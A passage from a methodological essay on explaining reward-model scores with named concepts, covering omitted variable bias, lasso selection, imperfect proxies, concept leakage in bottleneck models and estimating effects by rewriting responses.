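Some published methods omit variables that the researchers have already measured. Movva and colleagues fit a separate regression for each autoencoder feature and control only for the difference in length, so the other features are omitted variables. On LMArena, a feature for avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions is associated with a 14-point lower win rate. A response that declines such a roleplay probably also scores on the feature for refusals, which LMArena's users dislike most, so refusal may account for some of the 14 points. A joint regression on all 32 features would separate the two effects as far as the data allow, without new measurements.

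Joint regressions on long lists of concepts often use the lasso, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty). Calderon and colleagues use an L1 penalty to drop most of their concepts. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, use the lasso to pick the 32 of 128 autoencoder features that best predict a language-model judge's choices.

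The lasso selects concepts for prediction, so when two concepts overlap it can drop one with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the auditor has scores for confidence. A strong enough penalty still sets the weight on source-citing to zero, because confidence predicts much of what source-citing would. If the auditor then refits the regression on confidence alone, the weight on confidence is 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1. Source-citing seems not to matter, and the weight on confidence includes part of its effect.

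Econometricians designed a safer procedure, the post double lasso. To estimate one variable's weight, the researcher runs a lasso of the outcome on the other variables, called controls, and another lasso of the variable of interest on the same controls. The researcher then runs an ordinary regression that includes every control either lasso selected. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, show that both lassos can still miss a relevant control. One of their simulations has 500 observations, a true effect of zero and 200 possible controls, of which five matter. When the standard deviation of the controls is 0.15, the procedure almost always misses all five, and the bias is about 0.10, or a little over two standard errors. When the standard deviation is 0.5, the procedure finds all five and the bias disappears. The problem also appears with 10,000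 observations and 4,000 controls, though only for controls that vary less.

Many concepts are rare in text, so controls that vary little are common. A lasso may drop a property that appears in one pair in fifty because its variance is low, even if the reward model responds to it strongly. Calderon and colleagues had 624 concepts and 2,800 training pairs, a ratio not far from those in the simulations.

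The consequences are not always serious. Wüthrich and Zhu also estimate how much eligibility for a retirement savings plan adds to a household's wealth. The estimate is $35,670 without controls and $6,752 with 167 controls. On the full sample of 9,915 households, the post double lasso gave $6,624, close to the regression with every control, but in random subsamples of 400 to 1,600 households it could be badly biased. They recommend checking whether the estimate changes under a heavier penalty, adding controls based on prior knowledge, and using ordinary least squares with suitable standard errors when there are more observations than controls. The last option gives somewhat wider confidence intervals but suits a reward model well, since the model can score as many pairs as the auditor can annotate.

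Keeping every feature would still leave a lot out. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, the 32 lasso-selected features predicted GPT-5.1's choices with an AUC of 0.63. Features from a neural network trained on those choices reached 0.81, but at most 6 of its 32 features had a usable description. A plain autoencoder had 18 features with usable descriptions and an AUC of 0.61.

### When a longer list makes a weight worse

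Naming more concepts, the natural response to omitted variable bias, does not always reduce it. Clarke (2005) argues in *The Phantom Menace* that adding every missing variable to a regression removes the bias, but adding only some of them can increase it.

Suppose the reward model penalises length, with an effect of −1.0 per unit, and each extra unit of source-citing goes with 0.4 more units of length. If an auditor lists only source-citing, its reported weight now has two biases, +0.5 from confidence and −0.4 from length. These happen to nearly cancel, so the reported weight is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3, close to the true 0.2. If the auditor sensibly adds length to the vocabulary, and length and confidence are otherwise unrelated, the −0.4 bias disappears and the reported weight rises to 0.7.

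Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda (2016), in *Omitted Variables, Countervailing Effects, and the Possibility of Overadjustment*, find that such opposing effects are not rare in real data. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's interactive *Omitted Variable Bias* illustrates the argument and extends it to logistic regression. But Hosman and colleagues expect that adjusting for variables related to a missing one will reduce the distortion, and Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda's result doesn't contradict this as a rule of thumb. Vance and Ritter (2012), in *The Phantom Menace of Omitted Variables. A Comment*, also show that a relevant control can make an estimate more precise, especially if it is only weakly related to the variable of interest.

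A control can also worsen the distortion without any opposing driver. If it explains much of the variation in the named concept but has no effect on the reward, the driver's covariance with the concept is divided by a smaller remaining variance, and the slope δ rises. *Bias Amplification and Bias Unmasking* calls this amplification and finds that adding a separate constant for each group can cause it. Mostly Harmless Econometrics' *Comments on Bad Control* gives twin studies as an example. Comparing twins removes the influence of family background on schooling, but whatever makes one twin stay in school longer may also affect wages directly.

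Comparing responses to the same prompt can increase the distortion from an unnamed driver, such as confidence. Suppose half of the variation in source-citing comes from the prompts, because questions about history attract citations, and confidence is related only to the other half. The slope of confidence on source-citing is 0.5 across all responses but 1.0 within prompts, so pairing raises the reported weight on source-citing from 0.7 to 1.2. Auditors should still use pairs, since a reward model's training never compares scores between prompts, but pairing doesn't remove a driver that varies within the pair.

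Broad evaluative concepts cause a different problem. Language models that propose vocabularies often include helpfulness, and a helpfulness score may itself depend on both source-citing and confidence. If so, it is a collider, a common effect of two other variables, and controlling for a collider creates a correlation between its causes. Suppose source-citing and confidence are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the helpfulness score is their sum plus scoring noise, also with a variance of 1. The short regression on source-citing alone gives the correct weight of 0.2 and an R² of 0.04. Adding helpfulness raises R² to 0.52 but changes the weight on source-citing to −0.3, so an auditor who chose vocabularies by R² would choose the one that gives the wrong sign. The sign changes because, of two responses with the same helpfulness score, the one with more citations tends to be less confident,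 and the reward model gives less confident responses lower scores.

### What makes a weight true

These examples all started from a known true weight. A sceptic can object that for a reward model no such number exists. The margin is a fixed function of the text, so for any weight w the auditor can define a driver as

u = margin − wc.

The margin then equals wc + u exactly, with a driver effect of 1. If w is 0.7 in the running example, this driver is uncorrelated with source-citing and the short regression has no bias. If w is 0.2, the driver has a slope of 0.5 and the bias is 0.5. If w is −5, the bias is 5.7. All three values fit the data equally well, because each just divides the same function differently.

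The objection is correct about the algebra. The bias formula compares a short regression with a particular long one, and something outside the regression has to determine which long one matters. An intervention can do this. The auditor raises source-citing in a text by one unit, holds specified other properties fixed, and measures the change in reward. This rules out most ways of dividing up the function, but the result depends on what the auditor holds fixed. Adding a citation makes a response longer, and if the auditor trims another sentence to compensate, the edit changes that sentence too.

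The definition must also specify which texts to average over, because an effect can vary from text to text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which is more desirable in a summary than in creative writing. Its average effect therefore depends on how many prompts ask for summaries. An auditor can instead define the weight over a distribution of texts in which source-citing varies and everything else follows a chosen pattern. Researchers who study text call this weight an isolated effect.

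Even then, researchers must choose what the concept means. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call the rule that turns a text into a score a codebook function, and they hold that no single codebook is correct. The effect of source-citing therefore depends on how it is scored, and a rule that counts web links may give a different effect from one that counts named experts. They also advise developing the codebook on one set of texts and estimating effects on another. Otherwise the concept's definition depends on the data used to test it, and chance patterns can look like effects.

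Some tools already define effects by intervention. He and colleagues train their explainer to prefer explanations that the target reward model's observed behaviour supports. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) computes a concept's direction as the average difference between the model's activations on positive and negative examples, adds that direction to the activations, and takes the slope of the reward as the concept's effect. For agreement in the Skywork reward model, the slope is +1.002. The definition is clear, but if the agreeing examples are also more confident, the direction will partly represent confidence, and the slope will include the effect of confidence.

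### The case for describing correlations

A researcher may reply that an explanation only needs to describe what correlates with high reward. Movva and colleagues defend their features this way, arguing that "features need not be causal in order for models to learn them." This is a strong reply for a preference dataset. If citations and confidence usually occur together in the chosen responses, a reward model trained on that dataset may learn to reward citations even if the annotators cared only about confidence.

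The reply is also partly right for a finished reward model. In theory, the optimal chatbot under the usual training objective multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting, and then rescales. When the penalty is strong, the average amount of source-citing, c, changes by about Cov(c, r)/τ. That covariance equals the short regression's weight times the variance of c, as long as the auditor fits the regression to the chatbot's own responses to each prompt. With a true weight of −0.2 and a reported weight of +0.3, the chatbot would at first cite more, even though each citation lowers its reward, because its confident responses also tend to cite sources.

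The forecast gets worse as the penalty weakens. If each property is either present or absent, the highest-scoring response is confident and has no citations, so citing rises at first and then falls. The biased weight also misleads a developer who wants to intervene. Penalising citations would do little to stop the chatbot from becoming more confident, and rewarding them would encourage something that slightly lowers the reward model's score. If the auditor fitted the regression to other people's response pairs, in which the correlations are different, it may not forecast even the first step.

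Calderon and colleagues say that their method is not causal, but that logistic regression can be a useful approximation when it includes the relevant confounders. An auditor cannot tell from the regression itself whether it includes them.

### Confounders outside the text

When people label the data, annotator traits that the text does not record can also bias the weights, because in many datasets the annotator also wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers because of their work. In the pooled data, jargon is then correlated with winning. The confounder is the user's expertise, which no concept score computed from the responses measures directly. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would break the link between expertise and the kind of answer an annotator judges,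 although experts and other users would still have different preferences.

They simulated a similar case with HH-RLHF, which has some prompts for testing helpfulness and others for testing harmlessness. Using synthetic labels, they varied how often the annotator's goal matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, all three of their reward models scored just under 55% on mismatched pairs, even though they received the annotator's goal as an input. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches.

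It is also hard to tell from a person's choice which of many differences mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes, not a name that comes earlier in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats both explanations as equally plausible. The paper's method limits the model to 10 or 15 named dimensions and lets people correct the reasons it infers for their choices. Both steps improved the model's predictions in experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 participants. For chatbot responses, however, the 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, so unnamed drivers could still strongly affect people's choices.

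A regression on a reward model's margins has no confounders outside the text, because the model receives nothing else.

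## Proxies and concept scores that carry more than their names

Auditors who suspect an unnamed driver often add the closest variable they can measure to the regression and assume they have controlled for the driver. This variable is a proxy, which tracks the unmeasured driver with some error. It usually removes only part of the bias, and it introduces a new error.

### What a proxy leaves behind

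Take the earlier reward model, with a true weight of 0.2 on source-citing and an effect of 1.0 for confidence, which the auditor has not scored. The auditor notices that confident responses tend to have short sentences, so they add sentence brevity to the vocabulary, although the reward model itself ignores it. In symbols,

margin = βc + γu and p = u + m,

where c is source-citing, u is confidence, p is brevity, and m is everything else that makes sentences shorter or longer. Let c and u each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and let m be uncorrelated with both. The proxy's reliability, λ, is the share of its variance that comes from the driver, here 1/(1 + var(m)).

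Source-citing is also in the regression, so only the part of the proxy that source-citing does not predict can help. That part contains some confidence, with a variance of 1 − ρ², and all of the error, with a variance of (1 − λ)/λ. The error's share of it is therefore

θ = (1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²).

The proxy gets a weight of γ(1 − θ) and the concept gets β + γρθ, by a formula in Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2019), in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left*. Without the proxy the concept would get β + γρ, so the proxy multiplies the bias by θ. When γ is 1, the concept keeps false credit of

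ρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²).

With ρ = 0.6 and λ = 0.5 this comes to 0.3/0.82 = 0.37, compared with 0.60 when there is no proxy. The reported weight on source-citing falls from 0.80 to 0.57, which is still almost three times the true 0.2. Other reliabilities give these results:

| Reliability of the proxy | False credit to source-citing | Weight on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| No proxy | 0.60 | – |
| 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
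| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The second mistake is giving the proxy, brevity, a weight of its own. That weight is 0.39 in the driver's units, or 0.55 if the auditor rescales brevity to a variance of 1. The explanation would then present source-citing and short sentences as about equally important. But a developer who split every long sentence in two and kept the tone the same would see no change in the reward, because brevity only stands in for confidence. The auditor couldn't detect this mistake from the fit, since adding brevity raises R² from 0.50 to 0.70.

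A proxy also removes less of the bias when the concept and the driver are more strongly correlated. A proxy with a reliability of 0.5 removes 39% of the bias when the correlation is 0.6, but only 16% when it is 0.9.

Researchers often check robustness by adding a suspected confounder to the regression and seeing whether the coefficient of interest changes much. Measurement error in the confounder undermines this check. Suppose a confidence score has a correlation of 0.33 with actual confidence, the same as between Movva and colleagues' annotations and their autoencoder features. The score's reliability is then about 0.11, and adding it lowers the weight on source-citing only from 0.80 to 0.76, so an auditor could easily conclude that confidence doesn't matter.

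Pei and colleagues recommend regressing the proxy on the concept instead. Random error in an outcome doesn't bias a slope, so this regression still estimates the full slope of 0.6, only less precisely. It shows that source-citing and confidence are correlated, but not whether confidence affects the reward model's score.

If the auditor knew the reliability, they could work backwards to the true weights. Scoring each response twice would let them estimate random scoring error, but not the reliability they need, because sentence brevity can be measured perfectly and still be a poor measure of confidence.

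### Whether a poor proxy beats none

The economists McCallum and Wickens compared using a poor proxy with discarding it in *A Note on the Use of Proxy Variables* (1972). Aigner, in *MSE dominance of least squares with errors-of-observation* (1974), summarises their advice as always using the proxy if the aim is to minimise the bias that remains in very large samples. The formula above leads to the same advice, because θ is below 1 whenever the proxy contains any information about the driver. Aigner's own criterion was mean squared error, which also includes sampling noise. Sampling noise matters less to an auditor who can have a reward model score as many pairs as they like.

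The advice depends on the proxy's error being unrelated to the concept. Pei and colleagues warn that an imperfect control may not reduce the bias, citing Frost's *Proxy variables and specification bias* (1979) among other sources. This can happen in many ways with text. For example, citations make sentences longer. If each unit of source-citing lowers brevity by one unit at any level of confidence, adding brevity to the regression raises the weight on source-citing from 0.80 to 0.96. Brevity is then a collider, like the helpfulness score earlier, and controlling for it strengthens the link between citing and confidence.

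Epidemiologists have had a similar argument. According to *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (Kottler and Cochran, 2026), Greenland argued that adjusting for a yes-or-no proxy pulls an odds ratio towards the truth, but Ogburn and VanderWeele later showed that it can increase the bias in an average treatment effect.

Several proxies are better than one if their errors are independent. Bollinger and Minier (2014) find in *On the Robustness of Coefficient Estimates to the Inclusion of Proxy Variables* that including every available proxy minimises the bias on correctly measured variables. In the example, three proxies with a reliability of 0.5 each would cut the false credit to 0.21, and ten would cut it to 0.08. Scores from one language-model judge are unlikely to reduce it as much, because the judge's errors on one concept probably resemble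 its errors on another.

An auditor can also calculate how strongly a proxy must correlate with the true variable to guarantee that the sign of a weight is correct. In *Bounding the Effects of Proxy Variables on Regression Coefficients*, Pratt and Krasker (1986) start from a minimum value for this correlation and derive the range in which each true coefficient must lie, whatever the other unknown correlations are. In the original example, where the proxy's error is random, the correlation must be at least about 0.88 to guarantee that the weight on source-citing is positive. The actual correlation between brevity and confidence is 0.71, so the sign is not guaranteed, although it is correct.

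Large samples make this problem worse for anyone who relies on significance tests. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulate 120 summer days on which heat increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which have a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33. The regression with heat ratings produced a spurious link in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

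Westfall and Yarkoni also calculate false positive rates for tests that should be wrong 5% of the time. With 3,000 observations, correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists consider respectable, the rate is 16%. With 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, it is 25%, and it rises to 76% if the reliability drops to 0.4. An auditor with 30,000 scored pairs should therefore expect many concepts that the reward model ignores to come out as significant, which makes statistical significance a poor reason to include a concept in an explanation.

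### Using one proxy to correct another

Two imperfect proxies can sometimes remove the bias completely. The idea goes back at least to Griliches in 1977, and *Proxy Controls and Panel Data* (Deaner, 2018) develops a general version. The researcher divides the proxies into two groups and uses one group as instruments for the other. An instrument here predicts the proxy it is paired with only through the driver, so it can separate that proxy's useful variation from its error.

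In the example, the first proxy, p₁, is the absence of hedging words, and the second, p₂, is sentence brevity. Each equals confidence plus an error with variance 1, and the two errors are unrelated.

1. Regress p₁ on p₂ and source-citing. The fitted value is 0.39p₂ + 0.37c, which is the best linear prediction of confidence from brevity and source-citing.
2. Regress the margin on source-citing and that fitted value. The weight on source-citing is 0.2 and the weight on the fitted value is 1.0, both correct.

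The 0.37 in the first step is the amount wrongly credited to source-citing in the ordinary proxy regression. The fitted value now includes that amount, so it is no longer credited to source-citing.

For this to work, p₁ must be uncorrelated with both the concept and p₂ once confidence is held fixed, and p₂ must have no link to the reward except through confidence and the concept. Hedging words (p₁) may therefore affect the reward directly, and citations may lengthen sentences (p₂), but sentence length must not affect the reward directly and citations must not affect hedging. The general version requires full conditional independence instead of zero correlation.

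Both groups must also contain enough information about the driver. Deaner's condition for this is completeness, which means that no nonzero function of the driver averages to zero at every value of the proxies. If it fails, the driver can vary in a way that does not show up in the proxies. *Many Proxy Controls* (Deaner, 2021) shows that in a linear model a rank condition is enough, and that each group then needs at least as many proxies as there are confounders, which here are the unnamed drivers. An auditor can learn the number of confounders from the data if the other conditions hold, but a reward model may well have more unnamed drivers than the auditor has plausible proxies.

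Even when the method works, it corrects the weights on named concepts without identifying the hidden factors that drive the reward. Deaner counts this as an advantage, because the method needs weaker assumptions than a full model of those factors would. It is less of an advantage for an auditor, who also wants to know what the reward model is responding to.

Medical statisticians call the same approach proximal causal inference. Kottler and Cochran note that researchers rarely use it in practice, partly because the general version involves an equation in which small errors can make the solution very uncertain. They propose running a factor analysis on a set of proxies and adding the estimated factor to the outcome regression. This method is simpler, but it still assumes that the proxies have no effect on the outcome except through the hidden variable.

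### Two sets of scores from one text

Concept scores taken from the same response are unlikely to meet the conditions for proxies in Deaner's method, even if the concept vocabulary has dozens of entries and an auditor puts half of the scores in each group.

The errors will usually be related. For instance, a long quotation affects a response's sentence length, hedging words and number of citations all at once, whatever the response's own tone. A judge that favors a response overall may also rate it higher on everything. If the errors of p₁ and p₂ correlate at 0.5, the two-step method gives source-citing a weight of 0.46. If the errors are identical, the second proxy adds no information and the weight returns to 0.57.

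The requirement that p₂ not affect the reward is even harder to meet. When an economist uses two test scores as proxies for ability, the employer plausibly never saw either score. But a reward model receives the whole response, including whatever p₂ measures, and may have learned to respond to it in a way the regression can't detect.

*Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) addresses the first of these problems by inferring two proxies for an unrecorded confounder from two separate pieces of text, both written before treatment, using a different language model for each. It includes proofs that this design satisfies the conditions for identification and that other seemingly reasonable designs do not.

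The conditions can't be tested, so the paper offers a rough check based on the odds ratio between the two proxies, given the other covariates. A ratio near 1 would mean the proxies are barely associated, so at least one of them carries little information about the confounder. A very high ratio would suggest they also share errors. In experiments with synthetic data and real clinical notes, the check flagged violations. Estimates that passed it had low bias, and those that failed were often biased.

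A reward model's input includes no obvious second text to score. Scoring the two halves of a response separately would make the errors less alike, but both halves are input to the reward model, so extra confidence in one half is part of the driver, not an error. Another response by the same chatbot would show its usual tone, but not how confident this response is.

The method suits human preference data better. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's medical example, the confounder is the annotator's expertise. An auditor could estimate it from two of the annotator's other conversations, using a different model for each. Those conversations are not part of the comparison the annotator is judging, so they are much more likely to be related to the choice only through expertise.

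### When a concept score leaks

So far, each concept score has measured only its own concept, perhaps with random error. A score learned by a network can also contain information about something else. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models.

A concept bottleneck model has an encoder, which turns the input into a score for each named concept, and a head, which computes the prediction from those scores alone. Developers often train both parts together, with one penalty for wrong concept scores and another for wrong predictions. The second penalty trains the encoder to put any information that improves the predictions into the scores. For example, politeness scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both count as polite, but the difference between them can encode how confident the response is.

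Leakage biases a concept's weight even when the concept is unrelated to the driver of the reward. In an example where the driver is confidence (u) and the concept is source-citing (c), and the two are uncorrelated, a regression on accurate source-citing scores gives the correct weight of 0.2 and an R² of 0.04. If a learned score equal to c + 0.5u replaces the accurate one, the weight rises to 0.56 and R² to 0.38. The learned score still has a correlation of 0.89 with true source-citing, so it would pass most checks of whether it measures source-citing.

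Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a measure based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For concept i with annotation cᵢ, learned score ĉᵢ and outcome y, their concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. If y is which of two responses wins, and each is equally likely to win, H(y) is 1 bit. A learned politeness score that supplies 0.30 bits about the winner, when annotated politeness supplies 0.05, has a leakage score of 0.25. A companion measure makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts, to detect scores that contain information about each other.

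Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage entirely. Parisini and colleagues compare two models that both score concepts with over 99% accuracy and predict the outcome with about 99% accuracy. Giving the models the true concept values didn't hurt the first model's accuracy but lowered the second's by 30 percentage points, because the second model's head depended on information that the true values don't contain. When the group removed a significant fraction of the concepts from the training data, leakage rose in 14 of 15 types of model. An incomplete vocabulary therefore causes the named scores to carry some of the missing information.

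In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) use a different quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information about y that the learned scores add once the true concepts are known. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and learned scores together, then comparing their errors. This can detect leakage that CTL misses. For example, a learned score that lost some information about politeness and gained as much about confidence would have a CTL of zero, but adding it to the true score would still improve predictions of y. However, the estimate depends on the choice of classifier, and a few of their simulations gave negative values, which are impossible in theory.

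An auditor can run a linear version of this test by regressing the margin on careful human annotations, then adding the learned scores and seeing how much R² rises. The rise is an upper estimate of linear leakage because, if the annotations contain errors, a learned score may raise R² just by measuring the concept more accurately than they do.

The scores that Calderon and colleagues use come from a language model that was not trained to predict the reward, which removes one cause of leakage. But Parisini and colleagues warn that models built on language-model concepts can still leak, because the representations behind the scores may contain extra information about the outcome. Coarse scores have less room for this extra information. Parisini and colleagues treat models with independently trained yes-or-no scores as free of leakage by definition, but Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work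 that found leakage, though weaker, even in yes-or-no scores.

### Residual channels and the defence of leakage

Some developers add a residual channel, which carries information that the named concepts leave out. A hybrid concept bottleneck model has extra unlabelled scores beside the named ones, and the head uses both. Other designs add a second predictor that works from the network's internal representation, or try to name the extra dimensions afterwards.

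A residual channel improves predictions but can leave the concept weights undetermined. If the channel can represent any function of the text, it can offset any change in the weights, just as a suitably defined driver could make any weight "true" in the earlier objection. Training then produces one combination of weights and residual, for reasons that may have little to do with the concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is often necessary, because real concept vocabularies are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete vocabulary predicts badly. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the residual part to hold all the information about the outcome that the concepts lack. Localisation requires the information about each concept to stay in that concept's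 own component, where a person can correct it.

In his main example, models classify birds into 200 species using 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled scores was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as that model's. The hybrid model was trained with an extra penalty for mistakes it makes when given the true concept values. On average, 4.31 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the model without leakage, compared with only 2.01 when it was trained without the penalty. Two versions of the model without leakage, trained from different random starts, shared 4.45.

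This is good evidence that a residual channel need not displace the named concepts, but weaker evidence that the weights are right. The comparison covers only which weights are largest, and the model without leakage is itself a short regression with omitted variables. The 500 unlabelled scores rarely reach the top five, but together they must matter a great deal, since the accuracy gap is 26 points.

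Espinosa Zarlenga has since co-written a partial rebuttal, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). It proves that correcting a wrong concept score can make the prediction arbitrarily worse, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly does. This can happen because the head uses the concept scores and the residual together, so changing one while the other stays fixed can produce a combination that the head handles badly. The extra training penalty reduced this harm when people corrected every concept, but not reliably when they corrected only some, which is the usual case. A further penalty on corrections that increase the error helped substantially.

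In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) let the residual change with the concepts. Their model treats concept and residual scores as jointly normal, then converts them to yes-or-no values. When someone corrects a concept, the model shifts the residual by the amount the correlation between the two predicts.

Letting the residual shift with the concept makes sense for a doctor who corrects a diagnosis, because the correction is evidence about everything related to it. For an auditor, it brings back the original problem. A one-unit correction shifts the residual by δ, the slope of the driver on the concept, so in a linear model the prediction changes by β + γδ, the biased weight from the short regression. An auditor who wants to know what happens when a response gains a citation and nothing else changes should keep the residual fixed.

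### Reward models built from named concepts

A few research groups have built reward models that compute their scores from named concepts, instead of explaining the scores afterwards. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025), an encoder scores each response on ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity. A second network computes a weight for each concept from the prompt, and the reward is the weighted sum. Because concept labels are expensive, the group also tested ways to choose which to collect. Picking the labels with the highest expected information gain improved concept accuracy fastest.

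However, the experiment could not reveal an influence on preferences outside the ten concepts, because Laguna and colleagues generated the preference labels as a linear combination of those concepts. Real human choices would depend on other things too. Preference accuracy was about the same whichever labels the model received, even when its concept scores were less accurate. Leakage could produce this pattern, since the model learned concepts and preferences together, but the group did not measure leakage.

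ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, has 19 outputs, or heads, with labels such as helpfulness, safety and honesty. A small gating network computes each head's weight from the prompt, and the final reward is again a weighted sum. Laguna and colleagues object that some of the concept definitions repeat each other, that the annotations are spread unevenly across datasets, and that nobody evaluated the individual concepts.

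The heads overlap. Across 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF, the rank correlation is 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness heads and 0.86 between the safety and honesty heads. If helpfulness and correctness, the most similar pair, had the same scale, moving one point of weight from helpfulness to correctness would typically change the reward by only about a third of a point, so the split of credit between them means little. The directions that define the heads are nearly orthogonal, so the overlap probably comes from the language model's internal representation of the text.

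Correlation alone doesn't prove leakage, because helpful answers usually are correct. Pairs of responses that differ mainly in one quality give a better test, and some can be found in HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate human ratings for five qualities. On pairs that differ mainly in verbosity, ArmoRM's verbosity head scores the more verbose response higher 95% of the time, so its name is largely accurate. On 200 pairs that differ mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head scores the more helpful response higher 67% of the time and the safety head does so 71% of the time. That difference is too small to matter, but a head that measured only safety should have been close to 50%, unless the more helpful responses were also safer. This can't be ruled out, because HelpSteer2 has no safety ratings.

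ArmoRM's final score is an exact function of its heads and gating weights, so an explanation that uses them would leave no remainder even if every head were mislabeled. To measure how much of the score the named concepts account for, an auditor has to replace the head outputs with independent scores for the same 19 concepts. Any other information that had leaked into the heads then shows up in the remainder.

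## Testing a named concept by editing responses

An auditor can add a citation to a response, leave the rest unchanged and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions, rather than relying on correlations in existing responses.

### Why editing helps, and what edits change by accident

In the running example, source-citing has a true weight of 0.2 and confidence has an effect of 1.0, but a regression that omits confidence gives source-citing a weight of 0.7. An edit that raises source-citing by one unit and changes nothing else raises the reward by exactly 0.2. Both versions are equally confident, so the effect of confidence cancels when the auditor subtracts one reward from the other. The auditor therefore doesn't need to score confidence or even suspect that it matters.

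Real edits are rarely this clean. Adding "According to a 2019 survey" makes a sentence longer and probably more assured. If an edit changes source-citing by Δc and confidence by Δu, the change in reward per unit of source-citing is

β + γ(Δu/Δc),

where β is the true weight on source-citing and γ is the effect of confidence. This is the omitted variable bias formula with a different slope, which now depends on how the editor writes and not on how the original responses vary. If each unit of source-citing brings 0.3 units of confidence with it, the auditor measures 0.5.

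*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language-model judges, allows imperfect rewrites as long as their accidental effects are small compared with the intended one. This is hard to achieve when the named concept affects the reward weakly and an unnamed factor affects it strongly. Here, an accidental 0.3-unit change in confidence affects the reward more than a full-unit change in source-citing.

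Political scientists face the same problem in survey experiments, where they change one detail of a story and compare people's answers. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call two versions of a story information equivalent if readers of both hold the same background beliefs. If the beliefs differ, a difference in answers may come from a belief other than the one under study.

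In a survey experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a fictional country that was developing nuclear weapons. The story described the country as a democracy for some readers but not for others. Readers also answered questions about ten background features, including the country's region, religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version, their beliefs about all ten differed depending on whether the country was described as a democracy, and the differences resembled real-world correlations.

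Telling readers to think of the situation in general terms did not help. Stating the country's trade and alliances reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but not on region or religion. A story in which chance decided whether the country stayed a democracy worked best. In the story, a gunman either killed the president and the military then seized power, or only wounded the president and democracy survived.

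A language model that edits responses may make similar associations, because it learned from text in which citations and confidence often occur together. Telling it to "change nothing else" may work no better than asking readers to think in general terms, and listing properties to hold constant does little to protect properties that aren't listed. The auditor can at least score both versions for properties such as length and formality, much as Dafoe and colleagues asked about background features. This finds changes only in the properties the auditor thinks to score.

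### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with side effects by comparing two rewritten texts. The method has four steps:

1. Label each response by whether it has the concept.
2. Have a language model rewrite the response to reverse this, adding the concept if it was absent and removing it if it was present.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result to reverse the change.
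4. Score both rewrites and subtract the reward of the version without the concept from the reward of the version with it.

Write R for the reward and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of response y, with w = 1 to add the concept and w = 0 to remove it. The estimate for one response is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks the concept, and

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has it.

The average over all responses estimates the average treatment effect, which is the expected change in reward from adding the concept and nothing else. Averaging separately over responses that had the concept and those that lacked it gives two more effects, which can differ substantially.

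Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for citations and 0.4 for fixing the typos in a response, and the rewriter always fixes typos. The original response has no citations and scores 1.0. Rewriting it to add citations raises the score to 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, so comparing this rewrite with the original gives an estimate of 0.6 for citations. A second rewrite removes the citations but leaves the typos fixed, so it scores 1.4. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.2, the true weight of citations.

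The proof that this works in general relies on two assumptions. The side effects must come from the same distribution whether the rewriter adds or removes the concept, and their contribution to the reward must add to the concept's. The expected side effects are then equal in the two rewrites, so they cancel. Reber and colleagues describe these conditions as sufficient, and offer the proof as evidence that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer at all.

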